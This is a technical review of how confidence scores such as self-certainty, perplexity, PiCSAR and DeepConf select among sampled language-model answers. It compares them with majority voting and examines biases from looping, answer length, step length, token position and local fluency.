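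A program can also keep a looping response by accident. Pipis and colleagues report that Phi-4-reasoning often presented an answer and then endlessly repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text". If the program accepts the answer that came before the loop, the repeated text still counts towards the average. Counting it could even help selection, since the model looped more on easy problems, which it solved more often. An essay or a list may have no final answer to look for, so the program has to check whether the model stopped by itself.

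Some remedies for looping let a response finish but leave repetition in it. Once a model had used a set number of tokens, Twist and colleagues inserted the marker that ends its reasoning, which forced it to answer. This raised one model's average accuracy by almost 20 percentage points, but any loop before the marker stays in the response. Chen and Wang strengthened an existing penalty on repeated text. Across 1,800 responses from five models, the number containing loops fell from 167 to 34, and the number looping to the limit fell from 150 to zero. When a finished response may still contain loops, a program can avoid rewarding the repetition by leaving the reasoning out of the score or by checking it for loops first.

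Short repetitions in finished answers are harder to deal with. The labeling rules in *Right On Q* (2026) count a response as looping only if it has about eight consecutive repetitions or 1,000 characters of stuck text. They exclude a final section that restates the solution once and a conclusion repeated a handful of times. These rules are sensible for identifying failures, but the second copy of a sentence already gets much higher probabilities than the first. A modest amount of repetition can therefore raise a finished answer's average score and, if the answer is short, its lowest-window score too (see the last two rows of the table).

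A stricter filter would also remove good answers. Ettifouri and colleagues found that recurring phrases covered more than 60 percent of the text even in correct mathematics solutions. When Pipis and colleagues loosened their definition of a loop to ten appearances of a 10-token run, the share of QwQ-32B's responses classed as looping rose from 4 to 49 percent. They read responses that met only the looser definition and found nearly all were false alarms, such as solutions that kept using the same algebraic expression.

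## Selection experiments on fixed sets of answers

The most direct way to test a score is to sample a pool of answers, use several scores to select from that same pool, and count how often each score's selection is correct. Early tests of this kind used log-probability. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues sampled many programs for each problem from Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. Picking the program with the highest mean log-probability beat picking one at random, but picking the one with the highest summed log-probability did not.

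Google's Meena chatbot used sample-and-rank to choose its replies in 2020. When Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency in 2022, they included sample-and-rank as a baseline and found that majority voting was clearly more accurate. Later experiments have mostly tested whether a better measure of certainty can close that gap.

### Self-certainty against majority voting

Kang and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at a temperature of 0.6, then used each score to choose one from the first 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. They compared the scores on LiveBench-Math, a set of mathematics questions released after the model, so the model probably had not trained on them.

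Perplexity was useful with few samples. From 16 samples on, scores that use the whole next-token distribution generally did better than perplexity, but accuracy kept improving up to 64 samples only with self-certainty. With the other scores, including perplexity and entropy, it levelled off or fell. A larger pool contains more extreme values, so a score that is misleading at its extremes does more harm as the pool grows. Kang and colleagues link self-certainty's advantage to length, because it was the only score they tested that did not tend to rise with longer answers.

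They then compared self-certainty with majority voting on four sets of questions. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH contains competition problems, and CRUXEval-O contains questions about the output of short Python programs. In the table, "first usable" means the first sample from which an answer could be extracted automatically. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | n | Greedy | First usable | Self-certainty | Majority vote | Rank-weighted vote |
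|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math | 32 | 12.23 | 17.66 | 22.01 | 26.25 | 26.69 |
| GSM8K | 64 | 84.00 | 82.08 | 88.90 | 90.99 | 90.95 |
| MATH | 64 | 47.96 | 49.09 | 56.70 | 63.40 | 64.10 |
| CRUXEval-O | 64 | 39.88 | 42.93 | 45.83 | 50.42 | 50.85 |

Selecting answers by self-certainty is clearly more accurate than taking an arbitrary sample, so self-certainty carries information about correctness. But it is less accurate than majority voting on all four tests, and on MATH the gap widens with more samples. Going from 8 samples to 64 raised self-certainty's accuracy by about 2 points and majority voting's by almost 5.

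The last column combines the two methods. In this rank-weighted vote, known as Borda voting, the program ranks the answers by self-certainty and gives the answer at rank *r* a vote of

$$(n - r + 1)^p$$

With *p* = 0 this is an ordinary majority vote, and as *p* grows it approaches picking the single most certain answer. The table uses *p* = 1.2, which with 64 samples gives the top-ranked answer 147 votes and the last-ranked answer 1. Those 147 votes are only about 3.4 percent of the total, so the top-ranked answer can't win without support from other samples.

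The improvement over majority voting is only 0.7 points on MATH, and there is none on GSM8K. Kang and colleagues also compared several values of *p* on the test questions themselves, which overstates how well the best one performs. With *p* = 2, accuracy on MATH dropped to 60.02 percent, below majority voting, although that value gave the best result on CRUXEval-O. As a rule of thumb, they suggest *p* = 0.3 for up to 16 samples and *p* = 1.2 for 32 or more.

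A reasoning model gave similar results. On the medium-difficulty problems in MATH, with 64 samples from a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, selecting by self-certainty scored 84.08 percent, majority voting 87.62 percent and the best rank-weighted vote 88.06 percent. The gap between majority voting and the best rank-weighted vote is about five problems in a single run.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) repeated the comparison with 256 completed answers. Self-certainty scored 79.63 percent when used to rank and weight the votes, and 73.85 percent when used to pick a single answer from the same set.

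### Why rare answers can win

Kang and colleagues also tried grouping the samples by final answer, averaging self-certainty within each group, and returning the answer with the highest average. On MATH, this method was right 46.92 percent of the time with 8 samples and 32.94 percent with 64, far worse than taking the first usable answer.

Averages over small groups of samples vary more. If 40 samples agree on an answer, their unusually high and low scores largely cancel out, but the average for an answer that appears only once is just that sample's score. Drawing more samples therefore gives more chances for a lone wrong answer to get an unusually high score.

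Suppose that 40 of 64 samples reach the right answer and the other 24 each give a different wrong one. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, and correct samples score half a standard deviation higher on average, the right answer has the highest group average less than once in 1,000 tries. With 8 samples, 5 of them correct, it has the highest average about 35 percent of the time. In practice, wrong answers sometimes coincide, and easy problems produce few of them, so the real decline was less severe.

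Best-of-n is less fragile than this. In the same 64-sample example, the highest-scoring sample is correct about 85 percent of the time, because 40 of the samples are correct and any of them can score highest. But majority voting is always right in this example, since no wrong answer gets more than one vote. Best-of-n also becomes much less reliable if a few wrong answers score far above the normal range, which is the weakness Kang and colleagues describe in self-certainty.

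*Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) describes the same problem with a different score, based on the geometry of the model's internal activations. As the pool of answers grew, selection by this score increasingly picked outliers, and accuracy fell. A weighted vote can cancel out such errors with other answers, which is impossible when a program returns only the top-scoring one.

### Answers with no result

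In Kang and colleagues' samples for the second-hardest group of MATH problems, some outputs contained no answer that the program could extract. Perplexity tended to favor these outputs, but they had lower self-certainty. Perplexity also failed to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, while correct answers had higher self-certainty on average.

This result is better for self-certainty than its formula would suggest, since the looping answer in the earlier three-answer example had by far the highest self-certainty. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because not all of the no-answer outputs were loops. A program can also fail to extract an answer because the model ignored the required format, so a low score for the whole group doesn't show that loops have low self-certainty.

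In the main accuracy comparisons, Kang and colleagues masked these outputs so that no score could select them, mainly to make the results comparable with majority voting, which cannot count a missing answer. The masking also removed many of the outputs that the previous sections give most reason to worry about. The accuracy of selection by perplexity therefore levelled off after 16 samples even with help from this filter.

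The filter could make a large difference. Kang and colleagues report that fewer than 2 percent of the samples for the easiest MATH problems had no answer. At a rate of exactly 2 percent, a batch of 64 would contain at least one such output 73 percent of the time, assuming these outputs are spread evenly across problems. If perplexity ranked that output first, a program without the filter would usually return no answer, even on easy problems.

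Masking also affects the comparison with greedy decoding, whose single output counts as wrong if it contains no answer. On LiveBench-Math, self-certainty beat greedy decoding by 9.8 points, but taking the first usable sample beat greedy decoding by 5.4, so more than half of the apparent gain required no confidence score. The first usable sample is the fair baseline, and self-certainty beat it by 4.4 points.

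*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) mostly follows Kang and colleagues' setup but counts incomplete and truncated responses as incorrect. This is closer to a user's experience, since a response without an answer is a failure whatever the cause.

### PiCSAR: scoring the reasoning and the answer

Other researchers have returned to log-probability and tried to improve it. Ong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PiCSAR*, split each sample into its reasoning *r* and its final answer *a*. Their score for a question *x* is

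$$\log p(r \mid x) + \log p(a \mid \text{instruction}, r, x)$$

The first term is the summed log-probability of the reasoning. For the second, the program shows the model the reasoning again, tells it to state only the final answer, and measures how probable the sampled answer is. A short answer contributes few terms to an ordinary sum, so its probability is easier to see when measured separately. This measurement requires an extra pass through the model but no further training, and a smaller model can do it with little loss of accuracy.

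Ong and colleagues tested PiCSAR on five chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and on three reasoning models. With 32 samples from Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, PiCSAR was right 53.87 percent of the time, compared with 50.13 percent for majority voting and 51.09 percent for rank-weighted voting with self-certainty. In 20 of 25 comparisons on the chat models, PiCSAR with 6 samples beat the other methods with 16 or 32.

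The gains were larger for reasoning models on the AIME contests. With six samples from a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, PiCSAR selected the right answer on 61.11 percent of the 2024 problems, compared with 47.78 percent for majority voting. For 2025, the figures were 51.11 and 38.33 percent. Each contest year has only 30 problems, so a gap of about 13 points is a difference of about four problems.

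Majority voting also did unusually badly in these experiments. On MATH500, voting over 32 answers from Llama-3.1-8B scored about 50 percent, no better than greedy decoding. When Kang and colleagues used the same model on the full MATH set, voting over 64 answers beat greedy decoding by more than 15 points. PiCSAR's lead over majority voting may therefore be partly due to a weak baseline.

Comparing PiCSAR with trained reward models is more informative, because they also pick a single answer. With six samples per problem, PiCSAR averaged 64.47 percent on MATH500 across four models, while reward models with 8 billion and 72 billion parameters reached 65.00 and 65.70 percent. On GSM8K, PiCSAR scored between the two reward models. For mathematics problems like these, selecting answers by the model's own probabilities worked almost as well as using a separate reward model.

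Ong and colleagues also selected answers by the reasoning term alone, as a sum and as a mean per token, to see what each part of the score contributes. The table gives accuracy in percent for the three smaller chat models.

| Model and test | Sum, n = 6 | Sum, n = 32 | Mean, n = 6 | Mean, n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, MATH500 | 45.87 | 45.87 | 46.33 | 46.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 53.07 | 51.53 | 50.67 | 47.13 |
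| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 73.53 | 72.53 | 71.93 | 69.27 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GPQA | 30.64 | 32.32 | 29.80 | 27.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPQA | 29.12 | 32.49 | 22.05 | 18.35 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 45.96 | 43.77 | 43.43 | 38.05 |

With more samples to choose from, selection by the mean got worse in five of the six cases. For Llama on GPQA, its accuracy ended below the 25 percent expected from random guessing on four-option questions. Selection by the sum also got worse in three cases, but by less. Talwar and colleagues found the opposite for a base model, where the mean beat the sum, so neither can be the right default for every model.

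The sum favors short reasoning, which helps if long reasoning is usually wrong. For the distilled Qwen model on AIME 2025, incorrect answers averaged 15,761 tokens and correct ones 5,651. Ong and colleagues argue that the score rewards efficient reasoning and that the model is less confident when its reasoning rambles. But any score that penalizes length would have an advantage on such data, and they do not include choosing the shortest answer as a baseline.

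Their score also penalizes outputs without a final answer, though less strictly than masking does, by setting the second term to −10. This penalty is mild, because correct and incorrect solutions from Llama-3.1-8B differed by more than 20 in the first term. Changing it to −100 left accuracy at 53.40 percent, so missing final answers probably determined few selections in their test.

Some results in Ong and colleagues' appendix cannot be right. With six samples from Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, they list a length-normalized version of PiCSAR at 89.67 percent on MATH500, but only 84.00 percent of the problems had a correct answer among the samples. No method that only chooses among samples can exceed that limit. Given this error, small differences in these tables deserve little weight.

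### DeepConf: filtering before the vote

DeepConf uses confidence to choose a group of answers rather than a single one. Fu and colleagues generated 4,096 answers per problem with five open reasoning models of 8 to 120 billion parameters. In each run they drew 512 of these answers, kept the most confident 10 or 90 percent, and took a vote weighted by confidence. They did 64 runs for each setting. The problems came from four mathematics contests and, for three of the models, GPQA.

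Without a filter, weighting votes by average confidence made almost no difference. Both the weighted vote and the majority vote reached 83.0 percent across 23 combinations of model and test. Answers to the same problem probably have confidence scores too similar for weighting to have much effect. For example, if votes for one answer had an average confidence of 15 and votes for another averaged 14, weighting could change the result only if the second answer had more votes than the first, by less than about 7 percent.

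Keeping the top 10 percent of answers led to much larger gains and much larger losses. The table compares majority voting with three ways of choosing those answers, again in percent. HMMT is another high-school mathematics contest, and DeepSeek-8B is a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model and test | Majority vote | Average confidence | Lowest window | Last 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
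| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 84.3 | 79.0 | 83.9 |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3 | 88.6 | 87.3 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6 | 74.0 | 77.9 | 75.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 80.3 | 92.0 | 88.9 |
| Average of all 23 combinations | 83.0 | 83.9 | 84.4 | 84.5 |

The best-known result is GPT-OSS-120B's 99.9 percent accuracy, but the average gain was only about 1 to 1.5 points. In the two cases where filtering did worst, using the lowest-confidence window reduced accuracy less than using average confidence, as hoped, since a long confident stretch can't raise the lowest window's score. But average confidence did better on HMMT with DeepSeek-8B, so the evidence for the lowest window is modest. Filtering by confidence in the first tenth of an answer reduced average accuracy to 81.9 percent.

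In a separate analysis of 20 combinations, filtering by the lowest window raised accuracy in 12 and reduced it in 8, by up to 4.69 points. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to problems where the model was "confidently wrong". Keeping 90 percent of the answers was safer but gained only 0.17 points on average. The 64 repetitions make these figures precise for the problems tested, but a contest has only 30 problems, so the result can reverse if the model is confidently wrong on two or three more.

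Net accuracy also doesn't show all of a filter's effects. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) separates rescues, where a method replaces a wrong majority answer with a correct one, from regressions, where it does the opposite. A method with ten of each has the same accuracy as one that changes nothing, but is less predictable. The study also finds that a lack of correct answers among the candidates limits what selection can achieve.

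*Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested DeepConf-style scores with 128 answers per question and found that they barely changed the majority vote, except when a 10 percent filter sharply reduced the number of votes. That filter kept about 13 answers, compared with 51 in Fu and colleagues' experiments. A few wrong answers with very high confidence can sway a vote among 13 much more easily than a vote among 51.

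The window may also need to change with the task. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) applied DeepConf to a small Qwen model on problems that need little reasoning and cut the window from 2,048 tokens to 64.

DeepConf saves computation more consistently than it improves accuracy. It cuts off low-confidence answers early and can also stop sampling once the answers largely agree. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B used 84.7 percent fewer tokens with both methods than with majority voting over 512 answers, and scored 97.9 percent compared with 97.1 percent.

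### When the most confident answers are worse

Whether confidence helps at all depends on the model. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 answers per problem from nine open models on six tests, ranging from arithmetic to common sense. They scored each answer by the average probability of the least probable tenth of its tokens. They then pooled all the answers to each test and looked at the most confident ones.

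For a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy rose from 61.8 percent in the most confident half to 70.2 percent in the most confident tenth. It fell from 56.6 to 49.8 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and from 24.7 to 15.1 percent for Gemma-7B. The pool mixed answers to different problems, so this test differs from best-of-n. Mixing problems would normally make the confidence score look more useful than it is, because models tend to be both confident and correct on easy ones. A decline despite that advantage is strong evidence against using the score with those models.

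Selecting the most confident answers can also favor worse reasoning even when accuracy is high. Phi-4-Reasoning's most confident tenth of answers was right 79.3 percent of the time, the highest of the nine models. But when Pathak and colleagues had another language model grade the reasoning from 0 to 100, that tenth averaged 69.7, compared with 81.5 for the most confident half.

Many of these answers contained a short correct solution followed by a loop. One problem asked how many pages a day someone reads if each 249-page book takes three days. The model divided 249 by 3, correctly answered 83, and then repeated itself for about 8,600 characters. The response ranked in the 96th percentile for confidence. This is direct evidence that a confidence score can favor looping answers from a real model, as the invented examples and the measurements inside repeated text suggested.

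Scoring only the least probable tenth of the tokens did not prevent repetitive answers from being selected, because that tenth grows with the length of the answer. If a 100-token solution is followed by a 2,000-token loop, the lowest tenth contains 210 tokens, and at least 110 of them must come from the loop. An accuracy test still marks the response as correct if the program can find the final answer, even though a person reading it would get several pages of repetition.

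### Open-ended tasks

Few of these experiments involve tasks without a single correct answer. Kang and colleagues call code generation "open-ended", and majority voting doesn't work there. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, self-certainty did better than greedy decoding with both an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, and it improved with more samples. Universal self-consistency did worse than greedy decoding with the smaller model. With the larger model, it did better than greedy decoding but not as well as self-certainty.

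This supports choosing by self-certainty when voting is impossible. But unlike essays, stories or advice, programs can be checked for correctness with hidden tests. Fu and colleagues tested only mathematics and science questions, and Ong and colleagues leave open-ended writing to future research.

Zhang and colleagues' unsuccessful test of selective sampling is still the closest human evidence on open-ended writing. It used GPT-2 and tested neither self-certainty nor DeepConf, so it provides little evidence about using these newer scores to choose among essays from a current chat model. Essays also have no final answer to extract, so a program choosing among them could not use masking to remove the failed ones.

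## Tests of what confidence scores respond to: length, step structure and fluency

A confidence score can pick correct answers more often than chance by tracking a property that usually accompanies correctness, such as brevity. It will then fail on questions where the correct answers lack that property. Selection accuracy alone doesn't show whether a score measures correctness or only such a property. To find out, researchers can control for the property, or disrupt it on purpose, and check whether the score still picks well.

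### Length across questions and within one question

Self-certainty was the only score Kang and colleagues tested that did not rise with answer length. They conclude that a model could not raise it by writing longer, meaningless reasoning. Their plots don't support such a strong claim, because the plots cover only answers that the model happened to write. The earlier three-answer example showed that a long loop can have very high self-certainty.

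The plots also combine answers to different questions, whereas best-of-n compares answers to the same one. The difference matters because hard questions call for longer answers. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) sampled 20 answers per question from four open reasoning models. It divided the questions from three mathematics contests into thirds by how often the model solved them, and measured length in tokens of reasoning before the final answer. With a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, correct answers averaged 5,300 tokens in the easiest third and 12,400 in the hardest, while wrong answers averaged 11,100 and 16,800.

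Correct answers were shorter within each third, but a correct answer to a hard question was typically longer than a wrong answer to an easy one. A trend in a plot that mixes questions can weaken, disappear or reverse among the answers to a single question.

### An audit of DeepConf's lowest window

Mallappa compared answers to the same problem and found that DeepConf's lowest-window score fell as answers got longer, the opposite of the trend in most of Kang and colleagues' plots. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote 16 solutions to each of 200 problems from MATH500 and 300 from GSM8K. The rank correlation between score and length was −0.53 on MATH500 and −0.75 on GSM8K. A correlation of −1 would mean that the score ranked the answers exactly from shortest to longest.

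To measure how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, Mallappa used the within-problem AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a problem with a set *C* of correct answers and a set *W* of wrong ones, it is the share of correct–wrong pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score *s*:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|C|\,|W|} \sum_{c \in C} \sum_{w \in W} \mathbf{1}[s(c) > s(w)]$$

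If a problem has three correct answers and two wrong ones, they form six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, and a confidence score that ranks the correct answer higher in four of them gets 0.67. Random scores get 0.5 on average. Mallappa averaged the result over the problems that had both kinds of answer, so being high on easy problems and low on hard ones doesn't improve a confidence score's result.

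A second version removes the effect of length. Mallappa subtracted each problem's average from both the score and the logarithm of the length, then fitted a single line across all problems to predict the score from the length. The AUROC of the residuals shows whether the score contains any information that a token count doesn't.

| Ranking | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest answer first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
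| Lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest window, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Preferring the shorter answer beat DeepConf's score on MATH500 and roughly tied with it on GSM8K. With the effect of length removed, the score did no better than guessing. The MATH500 result is imprecise because only 31 problems had both correct and wrong answers. Its 95 percent interval is 0.372 to 0.607, so the score may still carry a modest signal beyond length. GSM8K had 96 such problems and a narrower interval of 0.463 to 0.575.

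Controlling for length may also remove some of the uncertainty that the score is meant to measure. If a model becomes unsure, backtracks and therefore writes more, the extra length is partly a result of its uncertainty. Confidence and correctness could therefore still be related, even though the score added nothing detectable to a token count in Mallappa's results.

### Why a minimum falls over longer text

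Longer answers have more windows in which confidence can drop. A 6,144-token answer, for example, has room for three non-overlapping windows. If their average confidences are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the lowest will be, on average, 0.85 standard deviations below the mean.

Mallappa tested the effect of length within single answers, so differences between good and bad answers cannot explain the result. For answers of at least 6,144 tokens, Mallappa compared the confidence score over the first 2,048 tokens with the score over the first 6,144. The score over the longer span was lower by 0.74 on MATH500 and 0.40 on GSM8K.

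Mallappa then shuffled the confidence values within each answer, which kept every value but removed the slow drift from one part of the text to the next. The fall shrank to 0.15. In another artificial copy, which kept the mix of slow and fast fluctuations but randomized their timing, the fall was 1.10 on MATH500 and 0.75 on GSM8K, larger than in the real answers. Slow drift alone is therefore enough to explain the fall.

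Among correct MATH500 answers, the rank correlation with length was −0.50 for confidence in the lowest window and −0.08 for average confidence, so most of the dependence on length came from taking the minimum. This does not explain the dependence on GSM8K, where most answers were shorter than one window. Their score was just their average confidence, which fell with length (rank correlation −0.50).

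Hesitation may be part of the reason. Token confidence dropped at words such as "Wait", to about 1.3 standard deviations below the answer's average on MATH500 and 1.0 on GSM8K, then recovered over about 50 tokens. The dip looked the same in correct and wrong answers, but wrong answers had slightly more of these words per thousand tokens (6.7 against 5.8 on MATH500, and 7.7 against 6.9 on GSM8K).

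Mallappa also tried other ways to process the confidence values. A moving average that mostly reflects the last few hundred tokens raised the AUROC on MATH500 to 0.684, still below that of ranking by length, and none of the alternatives helped on GSM8K. After removing the effect of length, confidence still fluctuated more from token to token in wrong answers, with an AUROC of about 0.55 on both tests, but adding this signal to the length ranking didn't improve it.

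DeepConf's early stopping did no better than sampling fewer answers on MATH500. With half the full compute, sampling fewer answers gave a majority-vote accuracy of 90.0 percent, compared with 88.4 percent for the best stopping rule. On GSM8K, the methods were within 0.6 points of each other.

These results come from one small model at one temperature, on two sets of problems with checkable answers. Solutions were limited to 8,192 tokens. On MATH500, 17.7 percent of solutions reached that limit, and the AUROC comparison excludes them, so the longest failures are missing. Fu and colleagues tested DeepConf on much larger models and harder problems, where length may relate differently to correctness. Mallappa therefore does not claim that confidence filtering fails there.

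### When a preference for short answers helps

A length bias can raise accuracy. Hassid and colleagues compared three ways of picking one of their 20 answers without using the model's probabilities. They excluded answers whose reasoning never finished, because many of these were endless loops. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

| Model | Longest | Random | Shortest |
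|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron, 49 billion parameters | 28.9 | 47.7 | 63.4 |
| Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 32 billion | 37.8 | 55.5 | 60.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 56.7 | 68.9 | 71.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 670 billion | 58.9 | 78.2 | 83.3 |

A score that tends to rank short answers higher benefits from this, as PiCSAR may have. The tendency is still a bias, because it would be just as strong when the longer answer is correct.

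On the hardest third of GPQA, correct answers were no shorter than wrong ones for any of the four models. For the distilled Qwen model, correct answers averaged 8,300 tokens and wrong ones 7,800. On AIME 2025, QwQ-32B was right 66.7 percent of the time when the shortest answer was chosen and 72.3 percent when one was chosen at random, but the test has 30 problems, so the difference is fewer than two problems.

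A solution's length seems to be partly a proxy for the model getting stuck. Hassid and colleagues counted words such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively" as signs of backtracking. The Nemotron model's correct solutions to the contest problems contained an average of 106 such words, and its wrong solutions 269. Longer texts contain more of any word, so the researchers also compared solutions of similar length. The correct ones still had fewer of these words in almost every case, except for DeepSeek-R1 on the mathematics contests.

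A program can get this advantage by counting tokens, without a confidence score. With up to ten samples per question, choosing the shortest answer beat a majority vote when there were few samples, but the vote overtook it for three of the four models as the number grew. Mallappa recommends that every study of confidence-based selection include length as a baseline, and the Nemotron results show how much of a confidence score's performance could come from length.

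### The improbable first token of a step

Two answers of equal length can still get different scores if they divide their reasoning into steps of different lengths. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, found that mean log-probability favours answers with long steps, where a step is roughly a sentence. They were choosing training data, but the calculation is the same as in best-of-n. Four large models each wrote five solutions to each of 800 mathematics problems, and nearly all the solutions were correct. The researchers computed the probabilities with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and kept the five best-scoring solutions to each problem.

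The selected solutions had clearly longer steps than the rejected ones, whose steps averaged about 30 tokens. The same was true when the researchers selected by lowest entropy. Nearly all the solutions were correct, so a difference in correctness can't explain the pattern.

The cause is the first token of each step. A new sentence can go in many directions, so its opening word tends to be improbable, while the words after it are easier to predict. If the first token has a log-probability of *f* and the others average *r*, a step of *L* tokens has a mean of

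$$r + \frac{f - r}{L}$$

If *f* = −6 and *r* = −0.4, a step of 8 tokens has a mean of −1.10 and a step of 60 tokens has a mean of −0.49, although the text after the first word is equally predictable in both. In a real example from Wang and colleagues, the 8-token step "But again, only some cases are covered" has a mean of −2.15. A 67-token step that also begins with "But again" has a mean of −0.41. This dilution is of the same kind as in the long product titles.

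Their simpler correction excludes the first token of every step from the mean. In the two examples, this closes only about a third of the gap, raising the short step's mean to −1.51 and the long step's to −0.33. The short step's second and third tokens, which stay in the mean, were also improbable, at −4.38 and −2.46.

The other correction keeps the first tokens but adjusts for how many there are. Let *Z* be the number of steps divided by the number of tokens. Wang and colleagues fit a regression that predicts an answer's mean log-probability from the average over first tokens, the average over all other tokens, and *Z*. If γ is the coefficient of *Z*, the corrected score is

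$$\frac{S(y)}{T} - \gamma Z$$

On the pooled data, γ was −0.68. An answer with 10-token steps has *Z* = 0.10 and one with 20-token steps has *Z* = 0.05, so the correction raises the first relative to the second by 0.034 per token. The coefficient is not very stable. For solutions by Qwen3-32B, γ changed from −0.53 to −0.04 when Wang and colleagues added total length to the regression.

They judged the corrections by fine-tuning models on the selected solutions. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 59.4 percent on MATH500 after training on solutions chosen by mean log-probability, which was worse than the 73.2 percent it scored after training on solutions picked at random. It scored 77.8 percent with solutions chosen by the simpler correction and 80.0 percent with those chosen by the regression.

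Some of that damage probably came from the mixture of sources. Most of the solutions chosen with the uncorrected score came from one of the four models, a distilled Qwen model that writes long steps, whereas those chosen with the corrected scores were spread more evenly across all four. In ordinary best-of-n, a single model writes and scores every answer, so step length should vary less and the preference for long steps should matter less. Wang and colleagues leave the effect on a model's own samples as an open question.

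### Later tokens are easier to predict

Token probability also depends on position in the answer. Shi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model*, sampled 100 answers to each of 1,500 reasoning questions from a three-billion-parameter Qwen model. After about the twentieth token, the average log-probability rose by roughly 0.15 for every 10 tokens. It also rose within sentences, by 0.08 for every 5 tokens. The very first tokens, however, had high probabilities because many answers open with stock phrases such as "To solve this problem".

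Wang and colleagues saw the same rise over whole solutions. For each of their four source models, longer solutions had higher mean log-probabilities because tokens near the end were more predictable. The mean therefore tends to rise with length even in text that doesn't loop, which fits Kang and colleagues' plots. Yet the solutions that the mean selected were shorter overall, averaging 9,800 tokens against 15,400 for the rest. The model with the longest steps scored higher than the other three at every length, and this outweighed the tendency of each model's longer solutions to score higher.

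Shi and colleagues correct for position by shrinking each token's probability:

$$p_t(y_t)\, e^{-\beta_1 t}\, e^{-\beta_2 d_t}$$

Here *t* is the token's position in the answer, *d*ₜ is its distance from the last sentence-ending punctuation mark, and the two β values set the strength of the corrections. A cap then limits the influence of very confident tokens. On a log scale, the first correction subtracts β₁*t* from each token's score. The average of *t* over an answer of length *T* is about *T*/2, so averaging the scores over the whole answer turns this correction into a length penalty of about β₁*T*/2.

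A penalty that grows at a steady rate cannot suit answers of every length. The measured rise in log-probability has to level off, because a value that starts at −1 and gains 0.15 every 10 tokens would reach zero, the maximum, after 67 tokens. In a long answer, a penalty that keeps growing would far exceed the bias it is meant to remove. Shi and colleagues found only small gains in their test. With 10 samples per question, the two position corrections raised accuracy from 61.02 to 62.36 percent, and the cap brought it to 62.47. Their method used the scores to guide the writing of diverse answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about choosing among finished ones.

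### Breaking the links between steps

*Reasoning or Fluency?* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested whether confidence scores depend on the logic connecting reasoning steps. Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini generated 10 answers to each question in five sets of mathematics, science and logic problems. Kim and Kim then disrupted the reasoning in the answers, scored the disrupted versions, and counted how often the top-scoring answer had originally been correct. If a score depends on the logic between steps, its top-scoring answer should be correct less often after the disruption.

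The tests used five methods. Masking hid the earlier steps, so the model scored each sentence given only the question, and a stricter form hid the question too. Shuffling put the sentences in random order. For paraphrasing, GPT-4o-mini rewrote each sentence separately. Truncation removed the end of the answer. The fifth method computed the probabilities with a small model of half a billion parameters instead of the model that wrote the answers.

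The table gives the percentage accuracy of answers selected by self-certainty, averaged over the five sets of problems. It is based on the detailed results in Kim and Kim's appendix, which conflict with the paper's main tables. The main tables list Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K as about 36 percent, while the appendix lists it as about 96 percent, which is far more plausible for this model.

| Model | Undisturbed | Shuffled | Small scoring model |
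|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 83.1 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.1 | 44.8 | 44.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 45.2 | 43.9 | 44.6 |

Results for masking appear only in the main tables. Hiding the earlier steps lowered Qwen's results by an average of 1.8 points, Llama's by 2.3 and Phi's by 0.2. Hiding the question as well increased the drops to 2.4, 3.7 and 0.3. Kim and Kim conclude that the confidence scores mainly reflect how natural each sentence is by itself (local fluency) and how common the text is in general.

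These losses are best compared with the confidence score's gain over random choice, though they look small next to the total accuracy. A random pick is often correct, and a disruption can only remove the accuracy that the score added beyond that. Kim and Kim give just one random-choice baseline, 23.9 percent for Phi on GPQA. Phi's accuracy without disruption on those questions is 21.7 percent in the main table and 29.3 percent in the appendix, so by the main table's figure the score had added no accuracy for a disruption to remove.

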